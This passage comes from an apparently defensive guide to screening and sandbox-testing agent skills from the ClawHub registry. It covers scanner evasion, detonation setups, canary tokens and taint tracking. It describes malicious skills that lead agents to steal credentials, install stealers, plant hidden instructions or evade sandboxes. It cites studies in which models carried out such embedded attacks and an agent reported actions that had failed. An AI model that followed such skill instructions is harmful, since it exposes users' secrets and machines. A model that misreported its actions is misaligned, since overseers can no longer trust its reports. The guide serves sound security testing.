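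Ji and colleagues tuned one of the disguises to Cisco's scanner, so the 10% is a result under deliberate attack, not a typical one. But Cisco's rules are public, so a real attacker could do the same. The disguises were less effective against a general-purpose agent that was simply asked whether each skill was malicious. Its detection rate fell from 84% to 57% at worst.

### ClawHub's screening and the skills that got through

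ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal in February 2026, after the first reports of malicious campaigns. According to OpenClaw, when an author publishes a skill, ClawHub packs the files together, computes a hash (a fingerprint that changes if any file does) and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If the database has no analysis of the skill, ClawHub uploads it for a fresh scan that includes Code Insight. ClawHub automatically approves skills that get a benign verdict from Code Insight, adds a warning to suspicious ones but leaves them available, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills daily.

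OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet" when it announced the partnership, because a harmful instruction in ordinary language won't match a virus signature. ClawHub also has its own reviewer, ClawScan, which gives a language model the scanners' findings and information about the skill's publisher and permissions. The model judges whether the skill's powers are disclosed and suit its purpose, then issues the final verdict. ClawScan can judge a skill malicious without any scanner's support, as it did for 50 of the 206 malicious skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset. According to ClawHub's audit pages, ClawScan does not run the skill or any live tests.

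Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were its main checks, and found five malicious skills that users could still download.

Two of the skills were presented as assistants for TradingView, a site for market traders, and used a fake prerequisite to install a data-stealing program on Macs. ClawHub's screening had passed one and had no verdict on the other, even though the earlier ClawHavoc campaign had used the same kind of lure. Only the program and the server that received the stolen data were new.

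The third skill, `omnicogg`, delivered Atomic Stealer from a server known from earlier campaigns. It contained an unusually large file, which many scanners skip, and VirusTotal returned a clean verdict. The security company JFrog had disclosed the skill publicly in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

The remaining two skills made money from the agent's behaviour. `money-radar` offered financial advice but directed users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the list of products from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations after installation. `letssendit` had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to launch a new token, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price. Neither skill needed a malicious program that an antivirus engine could recognise.

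OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so these five cases can't be used to calculate a miss rate. ClawHub has since changed its checks. It announced a partnership with NVIDIA in June, and by July OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed SkillSpector alongside VirusTotal and ClawScan's analysis. A later edition replaces VirusTotal with A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. Both editions warn that passing the checks doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe.

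### What to pass on to the sandbox

Despite their own results, Ji and colleagues still suggest scanning skills as a quick filter before a sandbox test, though they describe it as "hygiene, not a trust gate." At the 142 skills per second that Chen and colleagues report, scanning their 138,133 SKILL.md files takes about 16 minutes. Ji and colleagues' sandbox needs about two and a half minutes per skill, so testing the same number one at a time would take about eight months.

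Scanning also removes known malware. If antivirus engines identify a bundled file as a password stealer, a user can reject the skill without running it. For everything else, the individual findings are more useful than the overall score. Truong-Le and colleagues keep the severity and origin of each finding for this reason, and treat a rule match as a lead to investigate rather than proof of malice. A tester can use the findings to plan the run:

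| Found in the files | What to do with it in the sandbox |
| --- | --- |
| A line that downloads and runs a script | Keep a copy of the script and record what it does |
| Servers named in the skill's documentation | Compare them with the connections the skill makes |
| Passwords, keys or environment variables the skill asks for | Supply fake ones |
| Instructions that apply only to certain requests | Give the agent a task that reaches them |
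| Commands that delete or overwrite files | Put disposable files where the commands would act |
| Files the scanner skipped or could not read | Check whether the agent opens or runs them |

The tester also needs to know the skill's stated purpose to interpret the record of the sandbox run. If the scan finds no problems, the skill should still be tested in the sandbox, with tasks based on its description.

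## Running a new skill in a sandbox

A tester detonates a skill by giving it to an agent inside a sandbox, asking the agent to do a task the skill is supposed to perform, and recording what happens on the machine. Published systems follow much the same steps, and differ mainly in how closely the agent follows the skill's instructions and how much of the internet the agent can reach.

### Why an agent has to take part

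An analyst can test an ordinary malicious program by running it, but running every script in a skill's folder is a poor test of the skill, because much of a skill is prose that only an agent acts on. In the diagnostic-bundle example from Wang, He and colleagues, the agent builds the bundle by following the prose, so the upload script has nothing to upload if a tester runs it alone. The skill that blind-copies sales emails to an outsider uses the agent's own email tool, so it may have no script to run.

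Researchers have dealt with this problem in other add-ons. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) traces the method back to Hulk, which in 2014 tested 48,332 browser extensions by showing them web pages that adapted to what each extension looked for. In 2020, SkillExplorer tested 30,801 voice-assistant skills by sending them generated requests in ordinary language. An agent skill also needs a request, plus a model to read its instructions and carry them out.

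### The copy and the disposable machine

The tester first downloads the skill's folder without letting an agent install it, then records where it came from, its version and a hash of every file, including hidden ones. The test result applies only if the copy that the user later installs has the same hashes. Truong-Le and colleagues keep the original read-only and give the agent a second copy, which also lets a tester see whether the skill rewrote its own files.

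Most of the published systems use Docker containers as the sandbox. Containers are quick to create and delete, but they share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw in that core could let a program escape. Truong-Le and colleagues ran their containers inside a virtual machine and gave the skill's commands an ordinary user account without administrator rights. This setup is also sensible for a single user, provided the virtual machine shares no folders with the host.

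The sandbox needs whatever the skill requires to run. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), in which Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills, used containers that held fake keys and had Python and Node.js installed, since many skills include scripts in those languages. The operating system matters too. Ji and colleagues tested only 622 of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues had collected, because the others had no payload that the team could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox.

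The agent needs a real key to reach its model's provider, so this secret is hard to keep out of the sandbox. The tester can create a separate key with a low spending limit and cancel it after the run. A safer option is a small relay outside the sandbox that adds the key to each request, so the skill can never access it.

Recording has to begin before the agent loads the skill, because hooks and embedded commands can run before the model has read anything.

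### Choosing the agent and the model

The same skill can look dangerous or harmless depending on who follows it. Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrap*, gave several models 91 tasks, each combining an everyday request with a skill that contained an attack. Every model ran with a minimal set of tools, and six of the eight also ran in a full coding agent. These are some of the results:

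| Model | Agent | Attack carried out | Refused or blocked | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal tools | 75 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal tools | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |

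Zhuang and colleagues were measuring how safe agents are, so a refusal was a good result for them, but it doesn't help a tester who wants to see the payload. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code would have refused or blocked more than half of these attacks, leaving little to record, while Claude Haiku, also in Claude Code, carried out 72 of them.

The agent software also made a large difference. With minimal tools, 56 of Claude Haiku's 91 runs were inconclusive, compared with only one in Claude Code. A full agent seems to get more skills to the point where the attack happens. But runs through OpenClaw, also a full agent, were so unstable that Zhuang and colleagues don't treat them as reliable evidence.

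A tester can reasonably run a new skill with both an obedient model and the agent the user plans to use. The obedient model is more likely to trigger a payload, and the user's agent shows what would probably happen in practice. A refusal from the user's agent is not enough reason to stop testing, because Datadog saw one Claude model refuse the Clawsights skill and a later one run it.

A very old model may be a poor choice when the test needs an agent that follows a skill's instructions without refusing. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) used GPT-3.5-turbo to run suspicious ClawHub skills in a local copy of OpenClaw. A weak model may refuse less often, but it may also fail partway through a long set of instructions and never reach the harmful step.

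A test of the user's own agent should include the user's standing instructions, with any private details removed, because they can affect the result. When Zhuang and colleagues repeated the Claude Sonnet test with the standing instructions of an imaginary solo developer who never wants to confirm anything, the number of refused or blocked attacks fell from 56 to 52, though a difference that small could be chance. The tester should also approve all tools in advance, or an unattended run will stop at the first permission prompt.

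### Writing the tasks

The basic task asks the agent to do what the skill advertises. In Zhuang and colleagues' instructions for writing one, the request must be something a non-expert might really ask for and must not mention security testing. Each task comes with the files it requires, such as a recording for the request "transcribe this recording".

Testing a skill on one task is rarely enough, because some of its instructions may apply only in certain situations. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives further tests from the skill's own files. For every step that seems to go beyond the advertised job, it writes a small test plan. The plan covers what would trigger the step, what the agent would then do, why the job doesn't require it, and what evidence would show that it had happened. A language model then checks each plan against the files and discards any plan the files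 don't support.

The system then creates only the conditions the step needs. For example, if a script looks for a certain file before it acts, the system puts that file in place. If the run shows that the step also depends on something else, the system adds it and tries again.

Li and colleagues also run every task without the skill, using the same agent, starting files and budget. Without this comparison, a tester could blame the skill for something the agent would have done anyway, such as deleting temporary files when asked to tidy a project. In one of their examples, the agent deleted a folder and everything in it without asking the user, but only when the skill was present. A tool that judged the skill by reading its files had accepted a safeguard described there and rated the skill normal.

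Comparing runs with and without the skill is even more useful with hostile requests. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* uses ordinary requests and ones that probe for problems such as prompt injection and abuse of privileges. If the agent misbehaves after a hostile request, a run without the skill helps show whether the request or the skill was the cause.

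Agents don't behave identically every time, so it's worth repeating a task. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill once and caution that the agent might have explored different actions in another run. At the speed of Ji and colleagues' sandbox, ten runs of one skill would take about 25 minutes. At least one run should leave the agent free to choose the skill instead of starting it by name.

### Recording the run and ending it

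The most detailed record is a trace of system calls, which shows each file a program opens, each program it starts and each connection it makes. Guo and colleagues trace the agent and every process descended from it, because a skill's script can start other programs. Truong-Le and colleagues also capture network packets and compare the agent's home and temporary folders before and after the run. The comparison is much easier to read than a trace, but it misses any file that the skill creates and then deletes during the run.

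The agent normally sends whatever it reads to its model's provider, so network records may show a fake password leaving the sandbox even when no theft has occurred. Guo and colleagues therefore exclude traffic to the agent's own model service.

Most other traffic is encrypted, so a packet capture shows where data went but not what it contained. According to *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), SandyClaw, Permiso Security's commercial sandbox for skills, decrypts this traffic internally. It also logs the model's actions and any attempt to read environment variables. Ji and colleagues avoid decryption by labelling sensitive data when the agent reads it and following the label to the connection.

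The tester should also save the agent's full transcript, which may be the only evidence of an attack that changes an answer without affecting the machine. The transcript is weaker evidence of what happened on the machine, because an agent can report that it sent a file when the command failed. Truong-Le and colleagues therefore keep the agent's statements separate from actions that appear in the system, network or file records.

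Complete logs can help reviewers resolve disagreements about a skill. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, researchers ran 4,287 skills, and 762 triggered at least one runtime indicator. Two reviewers disagreed about nine skills and needed more evidence, such as network captures that showed credentials leaving, to agree on any of them. The logs should be stored outside the sandbox, where the skill can't alter them.

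Every run needs a time limit, because a skill may wait for input or loop forever. The published limits range from 300 seconds (Truong-Le and colleagues) to 900 seconds (Ji and colleagues). A long limit adds little running time when most runs finish early.

After the run, the tester saves the logs, cancels the agent's key and deletes the machine. Cleaning the machine for reuse is risky because a skill may have changed the agent's settings or memory files, which would affect the next test. Documents the agent produced should stay in the sandbox because they may contain instructions for the next agent that opens them.

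### Following the skill or skipping its dangerous steps

SkillDetonate, a sandbox by Ji and colleagues, lets an agent follow a skill as a victim's agent would. It runs the unmodified coding agent OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. If the skill tells the agent to collect a key and upload it, the agent is free to do so. SkillDetonate then bases its verdict on the resulting system calls, not on the agent's opinion of the skill.

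Truong-Le and colleagues give their agent, Claude Opus 4.8, a prompt that describes the skill's files as untrusted and limits the agent to safe local work, such as setup checks, dry runs and examples with dummy data. The agent must not send data out, run unknown remote code or take real actions on outside accounts. If a step requires any of these, the agent must skip it, record the command and the reason for skipping it, and continue.

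The faithful run shows a skill's actual effects. If a labelled file reaches an outside server, the tester knows the instruction works. The run can also continue into later stages, such as whatever a downloaded program does next. But the attack is real, so safety depends on the sandbox containing it. Even in a faithful run, the unmodified model can decline a step, and then there is no effect to record.

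The constrained run is safer and mostly produces evidence of intent. It can record a dangerous step even if the attacker's server has gone offline, when a faithful run might show very little. Truong-Le and colleagues give a skipped step a score of at least 85 out of 100 if it is clearly dangerous and comes from the skill's own files, though they rate directly observed behaviour more highly.

If the agent skips a download, the tester never learns what the downloaded program does. The agent also has to recognise a step as dangerous before it will skip or report it. If it sees an upload as an ordinary backup, it won't skip or mention it, and the tester has to rely on system and network records, as in a run where the agent follows every instruction. The steps the agent does skip are often written plainly in SKILL.md, where a careful reader could have found them.

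The prompt also protects less than a blocked connection does, because it only restricts what the model does, and an embedded command runs without waiting for the model. A constrained run therefore needs the same isolation as a faithful one.

The faithful run is the better main test when the tester has a well-isolated machine and fake data. The constrained run makes sense as a cautious first pass, or when the sandbox needs real internet access.

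### Instructions that appear during the run

A skill can write new instructions for the agent while it runs. For example, a legitimate setup script might inspect a project and write a guide to it for the agent to follow. An attacker can use the same ability to keep harmful instructions out of the skill's folder until after a scan, and an agent in a test might stop before reading them.

Ji and colleagues address this with a technique they call closure lift. A skill's "closure" is the files in its folder at installation plus any it later creates there. SkillDetonate watches the folder through a layer that handles every file access. When a new file looks like written instructions, for example because its name ends in `.md`, SkillDetonate gives the text to the agent in the same session, and the agent treats it as if it had come with the skill. If those instructions lead to another file of instructions,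 the process repeats.

Closure lift raised SkillDetonate's detection rate from 30% to 95% on skills that Ji and colleagues had packed so that their real instructions appeared only at run time. It covers only the skill's own folder, so it doesn't apply to instructions that a skill writes elsewhere. It may also lead the agent to follow a document that the skill produced for a human reader, so a tester should check where a suspicious action started.

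Someone without SkillDetonate can do a slower version by hand. After each run, they look for new text files and, if any contain instructions, start another run in which the agent follows them.

### A blocked, simulated or live network

Blocking the network stops everything from leaving the sandbox except the agent's requests to its model, and even those don't need the network if the model runs locally. This protects everyone else and is easy to set up. A test with the network blocked still reveals attempts to download a fake prerequisite, the most common attack in Guo and colleagues' collection. An attempt to fetch an unknown program from an unrelated address is a strong warning sign.

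Blocking network access in the sandbox hides what a malicious skill would have done once connected. If the skill tries to download a program, the download fails, and the tester can't see which files the program would have taken. Ji and colleagues found that a malicious skill can silently do nothing when a server or account it expects is missing. Many harmless skills also fail without a network, so a tester learns very little from running a weather skill that can't reach a weather service.

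A simulated network replaces real services with fake ones. Zhuang and colleagues redirect a skill's outside traffic to addresses that lead nowhere and to stand-in services that log what they receive. In one of their tasks, the user asks the agent to send a status email, and a template in the skill adds a hidden recipient. The stand-in mail service writes each message to a file, where the extra address is easy to see. On a real account, a list of connections would have looked normal, as with the blind-copied sales emails.

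The weakness of simulation is that somebody has to decide how the fake services reply. Li and colleagues simulate the environment with a language model, which is flexible but may reply differently from a real server. If a skill tries to download a second program from an attacker's server, no simulation can recreate that program. The tester can sometimes download it separately, on a machine with nothing else on it, and have the fake server supply the copy.

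A live network removes these obstacles, and SkillDetonate uses one. Sensitive files in its sandbox yield only meaningless markers, so the tester's secrets are not at risk, but other people may be. A payload could send spam, attack another site or help flood a server with traffic, and a reverse shell would let the attacker do any of these from the sandbox. An agent following a malicious skill could also post messages or open accounts on real services. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations from test environments that had internet access by mistake.

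It is therefore best to start with a simulated network and open it gradually. If the record shows that a skill needs a particular package registry or documented service, the tester can allow that one address and run the task again. Outgoing email, the tester's home or office network and all other addresses stay blocked. A fully live run is better left to teams that can watch it continuously and cut the connection.

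### A configuration for the test

The last column below is a reasonable starting point for someone testing a single skill.

| Setting | SkillDetonate | Truong-Le and colleagues | Starting point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | Docker container | Docker container in a virtual machine, ordinary user account | The same as Truong-Le and colleagues, with no shared folders |
| Agent and model | OpenCode with a DeepSeek model | Claude Opus 4.8 | An obedient model, then the user's own agent |
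| Dangerous steps | Left to the agent, as in normal use | Skipped and written down | Followed, unless the network is live |
| Tasks | One agent session per skill | One attempt per skill | Several tasks, each with and without the skill |
| Recording | System calls and file access | System calls, packets, file changes and agent output | All of these, stored outside the sandbox |
| New instructions | Given to the agent automatically | No special handling | Checked by hand and followed in another run |
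| Network | Live | Recorded; the prompt forbids sending data out | Simulated, with single addresses opened as needed |
| Time limit | 900 seconds | 300 seconds | 900 seconds |

Before testing anything suspicious, it helps to try the setup on a harmless skill such as `summarize-changes` and on a home-made one that reads a dummy file and sends it to a fake server. If the logs don't show both the file read and the connection made by the home-made skill, the recording is broken.

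### Signs that a run was invalid

A run with no suspicious behaviour counts as clean only if the skill had a fair chance to act. If a test never reached the behaviour in question, Li and colleagues mark it as unresolved and don't count it in the skill's favour. Zhuang and colleagues fix technical failures and repeat the run, or record it as inconclusive if they can't fix the failure.

An agent's refusal may point to a real attack, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 with minimal tools also refused 5 of 50 harmless tasks in Zhuang and colleagues' tests. The tester should find the instruction that the agent objected to and see what that instruction does when another model follows it.

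| Sign in the record | What probably happened | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent never opened SKILL.md | The request didn't match the description, or the skill wasn't loaded | Reword the request, then start the skill by name |
| An error about a missing program or library | A script stopped before it reached the payload | Install what is missing and repeat |
| A syntax error in a script | The code can't run as published, or the download is damaged | Check the hashes and compare with the registry's copy |
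| A server didn't answer, or a key was rejected | The skill gave up early | Add a fake service that accepts the fake key |
| The agent refused or skipped a step | That step had no effect to record | Keep the refusal as a lead and try another model |
| The run reached its time limit | Later steps never ran | Allow more time or set a smaller task |
| A log is empty or stops early | The recording failed, or something interfered with it | Repair the recording and start again on a new machine |

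## Planting canary tokens and tracking data

Many events in the record of a sandbox run are ambiguous. If a skill for resizing images opens a settings file and then contacts a server, it may be loading the user's preferences and checking for an update, or it may be stealing a key. A canary token in the settings file can show which it is doing, because an update check doesn't need to send the token.

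### Reading, sending and using a token

A tester can use a canary token to detect when a program reads it, when it leaves the sandbox, or when somebody later tries to log in with it.

A read shows only that something opened the file. A backup skill opens every file in the folders it copies, and a search for the word "invoice" may open everything in the user's home directory. The agent may read a settings file to learn how a project works. A read is suspicious when nothing in the task calls for it, so the tester should note which program opened the file and which instruction led to it.

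A token that leaves the sandbox is much stronger evidence, but the destination matters. A backup skill that uploads a folder to the user's chosen storage service will send any token in that folder, as intended. Agents also leak secrets without any malicious skill. Niu, Qu and colleagues planted fake credentials in 406 test tasks for OpenClaw and two related agents (*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, 2026). In some of them, the user asks the agent to read a project's settings, summarise them in a Google document and email the link to colleagues. The agent can copy the passwords into both the document and the email. Running the same task without the skill helps the tester distinguish such accidental leaks from theft.

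An attempt to use the token shows that somebody extracted the secret and took it for a working key. If the attempt comes from an unknown address after the run has ended, there are few innocent explanations. During the run, the agent itself may be using the token, because a skill for managing cloud servers, for example, is supposed to log in with the cloud key it finds.

A legitimate agent may use a planted key even when it has the correct one. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes an agent that had the correct key in its instructions but instead used a second key it found on a debugging page. The researcher had planted that key to look like a leak. This happened in a single session with a small model, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. Ghifiardi recommends treating use of a token as strong but not conclusive evidence.

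| Signal | What it proves | Innocent causes that remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | A program opened the file | Backups, searches, an agent exploring a project |
| Sent | The secret went to a particular address | A backup to the user's own storage, the agent's traffic to its model, a careless summary |
| Used | Somebody treated the secret as a working key | An agent or cloud skill logging in with the key it found |

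A skill can also collect secrets without sending them off the machine during the test. One of the skills in Niu and colleagues' tests, `image-gen-plus`, has a script that appears to set up logging but copies environment variables and credential files into a hidden file. Another has the agent copy a project's passwords into its memory file as an "Environment Baseline", and the agent displays them in a later session when the user asks it to verify some settings. Searching only the network traffic would miss both skills, so Niu and colleagues search for their tokens in nine places, including memory files, new files in the workspace, scheduled jobs and the log of the agent's tool calls.

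### Inert strings and live keys

An inert token is a made-up string that doesn't work anywhere. Nothing happens when a thief tries to use it, so the tester has to look for it in the records. Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)*, the documentation for an agent-testing tool, recommends inert tokens because a leaked one exposes nothing real. An inert token is also harmless if the tester forgets to delete it.

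A live token is a real key that raises an alarm when someone uses it. The best-known kind is a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Trend Micro describes it as a valid key for an account with no permissions, so it identifies whoever tries it without letting them do anything. The security company Thinkst has offered these keys for free since 2017. According to Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025), customers leave them in code repositories, cloud settings and the disks of virtual machines, and get an email if anyone uses one.

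Live canary tokens can expose a theft that nobody saw happen. In April 2025, an attacker exploited a badly configured automated workflow at the software company Grafana Labs. According to Wiz's *Grafana GitHub Action attempted supply chain attack*, the attacker copied a public repository, added a command that collected the workflow's environment variables, encrypted the result and later deleted the copy. Because of the encryption, searching the outgoing data for a known password would have found nothing. But the attacker also tried to use a canary token, and Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) credits these tokens with revealing the attacker's activity.

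An alert from a canary AWS key can arrive late or not at all. Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* warns that Amazon's logging can delay an alert by 2 to 30 minutes. Tracebit, which sells such tokens, adds in *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* that Amazon's activity log doesn't record every request, so a thief could use a key without triggering an alert. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a fix for one such gap. Amazon also reports when each key was last used, and Thinkst sends an alert if that date is later than the last use in the activity log.

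Inert tokens suit most sandbox runs. If the sandbox simulates the network, a stolen key reaches only the tester's fake server, so no thief can try it and a live token has no advantage. A live token becomes useful when the tester opens the network, because it can raise an alarm when a thief tries it, even if the skill encrypted it before sending it. The tester then has to keep the token active after deleting the sandbox. Wiz says the Grafana attacker seemed to be collecting credentials for future use, and that such attackers often return days or weeks later.

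### Where to plant the tokens

Canary tokens should go where real secrets are usually kept. Each place should get a different value, so that a tester who finds a token in outgoing data can tell where the skill got it.

| Place | Fake secret | Who might touch it innocently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A project's `.env` file | Database password or payment key | A skill that starts or tests the project |
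| The `~/.ssh` folder | Private key for logging in to other machines | A skill that connects to a server or code host |
| Cloud settings, such as `~/.aws/credentials` | Cloud key | A skill that manages cloud services |
| Environment variables | Access token for an online service | Any program that prints its settings when it fails |
| The agent's own settings and saved logins | Login for a connected service | The agent, when it uses that service |
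| The agent's context | A key among the agent's standing instructions | The agent, when asked to describe its setup |

The agent's context needs its own token because some malicious skills never open a credential file. The `api-helper` skills instruct the agent to send out all available keys, which could include keys the model has already seen. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) place fake keys in the text the model reads and store the real ones where only the agent's tools can reach them. Stealing a key from the context involves no file access that the tester could detect, so the tester has to look for the key in the agent's replies and tool calls.

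A decoy can be in a plausible place and still go untouched. In Ghifiardi's first experiment, an attacking agent could find a fake key in a backup file, but a debugging page also exposed a real one. The agent took the real key, stole the records in six requests and never opened the backup file. Ghifiardi then removed the real key and put a fake one on the debugging page. An agent running a different model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions. Because the models and tasks differed, the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest putting a decoy where the attacker has to look. For a skill, that means the files and variables mentioned in its instructions and scripts, as well as the standard locations.

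If a weather skill needs a key for its weather service, it is normal for the skill to send the fake key there, but sending it anywhere else is misuse. Sending any of the other tokens is also misuse, because the skill has no reason to handle them.

### Fresh values and believable decoys

Every run needs new values. If two skills see the same fake password and someone tries it a week later, the tester can't tell which skill leaked it. An old value may also remain in a log or an agent's memory file and cause a false alarm in the next test. Niu and colleagues give each token a random ending of six letters and digits (36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, combinations) and run every task in a new container, so a match points to one task.

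For live AWS tokens, this is easier with temporary keys than with permanent ones. Tracebit puts the limit at 10,000 active permanent keys per account, while the number of temporary keys is effectively unlimited.

The token also has to look real, and some tokens made for testing don't. Niu and colleagues' tokens begin with `CANARY_`, and Dreadnode's begin with `DN-CANARY-`. The prefix makes a token easy to find and delete. The word "canary" in the string also makes it hard to accept Niu and colleagues' claim that an agent can't tell their tokens from real credentials by appearance. A tester who expects a careful attacker should use ordinary-looking values and keep a list of them outside the sandbox.

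A decoy needs to fit the company it imitates as well as have the correct format. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) compared 32 decoys made from generic templates with 32 built around imaginary companies, whose database addresses, account names and service names were consistent with one another. A scoring program rated the two sets almost equally for correct format, at 0.84 and 0.88 out of 1, but gave the generic decoys 0.40 and the tailored ones 0.71 for fit with the company. Part of that gap was built in, because the program gave points for company-specific names, which the tailored decoys contained by design. The paper also reports that "human acceptance" rose from 6% to 100%, but no people took part, and the program calculated that figure from its other scores.

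This suggests inventing one small company or freelancer for the sandbox and using the same names in every file. Placeholder text such as `example.com` or `changeme` is best avoided because scanning tools and attackers both recognize it.

Using a decoy may also reveal that it is fake. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decoy computer systems and language models, reports that this often happens when someone downloads or uses files. A fake database password is more convincing if a fake database accepts it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified 97% of decoy systems when its prompt listed clues to look for, and 19% without the clues. The test used whole systems on a network, not fake keys in a folder, but a skill's author could give an agent similar clues.

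### The chance of catching a thief

Chauhan and Revankar give a formula for how likely fake credentials are to expose a theft. Suppose a machine holds m real credentials and k fake ones, and a thief who can't tell them apart takes one at random. Let β be the chance that a stolen token fails to raise an alert. Then:

P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

The fraction is the chance that the thief picks a fake credential, and 1 − β is the chance that the alert then works. With three real credentials, nine fake ones and a 5% chance of a missed alert, the chance of detection is 9/12 × 0.95, or about 71%. Tripling the number of fakes to 27 raises it to 27/30 × 0.95, or about 86%. It can't exceed 95% however many fakes the defender adds, because they make the thief more likely to pick one but don't make the alert more reliable.

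Chauhan and Revankar call this "a simple modeling assumption, not a security theorem". The assumption fails if the thief can tell which key is real, for example from a note naming the database it opens. The thief then takes that key, however many fakes there are. The assumption is too pessimistic about the data-stealing programs that many malicious skills deliver, because these programs copy every credential they find and so always pick up a token.

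A sandbox should contain no real credentials, so m = 0 and the fraction is k/k, which equals 1 for any number of tokens. Any credential the thief takes is fake, and with the same 5% chance of a missed alert, the chance of detection is 95%. Extra tokens are still worth planting, but only to cover more places. The key the agent uses to reach its model is the one real credential likely to be in the sandbox. If it is there, m = 1, which is another reason to keep it in a relay outside.

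The formula assumes that a theft takes place, which is the main uncertainty in a sandbox. The skill may not act during the run, or it may detect the decoys and avoid them. If a is the chance that the skill takes a token during a run, the chance of detection is a × (1 − β). For a skill that takes a token in half of all runs, this is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%. Three independent runs would raise it to about 86%. But if the skill detects the sandbox every time and takes nothing, a is zero and no number of identical runs will expose it.

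### Why searching for the token can fail

The 5% for β is only an example. The real figure depends on how the tester looks for the token and on what the skill does to it before sending it.

The simplest method is to search the outgoing data for the exact string, but this fails if the skill changes it. For example, Base64, a common way to write data as plain letters and digits, turns `canary-7` into `Y2FuYXJ5LTc=`. The receiver can decode this instantly, but a search for `canary-7` won't find it. Harmless programs also encode and compress data, so encoding alone doesn't prove theft.

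Dreadnode's tool handles the common cases by decoding Base64 and two other standard formats before it searches. This works only for formats that the tool supports and that need no key, so it would not have helped with the Grafana theft, where the attacker encrypted the data.

A secret can also leak in small pieces. Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial conversations in which an agent gave away parts of a secret over 20 turns. An exact search detected none of the leaks, while a method that added up the estimated leakage over the whole conversation detected 90%. In a separate test of single-turn attacks, searching the output for planted tokens detected 30%, with no false alarms. Attacks that never touched a token also counted as misses, so this figure doesn't estimate 1 − β, but it does show that a text search may catch little by itself.

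### Following a label instead of the text

SkillDetonate, from Ji and colleagues, follows labels on sensitive data, so it doesn't need to recognise the secret in what leaves the sandbox. This is a form of taint tracking, which malware analysts have long used on ordinary programs.

The labels come from the layer that handles every file access in the sandbox. If the agent or a script opens a file in the skill's own folder, the layer returns the real contents. If it opens a file in a listed sensitive location, such as anything in `~/.ssh` or any file ending in `.env`, the layer returns a new label like `#data1`. The layer reports all other files as missing. The agent or script never receives a password, real or fake, and SkillDetonate records which file each label stands for.

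From there the data can travel in three ways. SkillDetonate uses the record of system calls to track data between programs. If a program reads a labelled file, every file it writes afterwards gets the label too, whatever the contents, so compressing or encrypting the data doesn't remove the label. When a single program encodes data and sends it without saving a file, SkillDetonate tracks the values inside the program.

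The third way is through the model's context, where ordinary taint tracking can't follow the data. A model might read a password in one step and type it into a command ten steps later, and no system call connects the two. SkillDetonate shows the model only the label `#data1` instead of the sensitive data, so if `#data1` appears in a command, the data must have come from the sensitive file. The link could break if the model rewrote or encoded the label instead of repeating it exactly.

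An invented skill, `invoice-tidy`, renames invoices by date. Its instructions also have the agent prepare an "error report" containing the project's settings. The table shows how SkillDetonate would compare with an exact search for an ordinary fake password in the same `.env` file.

| What happens | What the exact search finds | What SkillDetonate records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent opens the project's `.env` file | Nothing has left yet | The agent receives `#data1`, which stands for that file |
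| The agent writes the settings into `report.txt` in the skill's folder | The password, if the tester also searches new files | `report.txt` contains `#data1` and gets the label |
| A script encrypts `report.txt` and saves it as `report.bin` | Nothing in the new file | The script read a labelled file, so `report.bin` gets the label |
| A second program sends `report.bin` to an unknown server | Nothing, because the data is encrypted | Labelled data has reached an address that is not on the approved list, which raises an alert |

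The alert includes the data's full path from the `.env` file to the server. A tester can trace it back to the instruction in SKILL.md to create an error report and decide whether renaming invoices requires one.

The tracking can also produce false links. If a program reads a labelled file and then writes a harmless one, the harmless file still gets the label, so a label shows only that sensitive data could have reached a file.

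### Rules for secrets and for writes

SkillDetonate raises alerts under two rules. The confidentiality rule is that data from a sensitive file must not reach an outside address that isn't on an approved list. `invoice-tidy` breaks this rule when it sends `report.bin`. Opening the `.env` file or contacting the server alone would not break it, so many harmless skills don't trigger false alarms.

The integrity rule covers changes to the machine. Once the agent has read the skill, it may write only to permitted places, such as the skill's own folder, when acting on the skill's behalf. The skill also breaks the rule if it downloads, installs or runs a program from an untrusted source. The rule covers attacks that involve no secrets. The fake prerequisites in the ClawHavoc campaign would break it as soon as the agent fetched the program, and `project-init` would do so by adding a hook to Claude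 Code's settings file.

Both rules depend on lists that the tester writes. A backup skill will break the confidentiality rule unless the user's storage service is on the approved list. But approving a service allows all data sent to it, including data sent to an attacker's account there. Similarly, a skill that makes slides needs permission to save them, and allowing a single output folder is safer than allowing the whole home directory.

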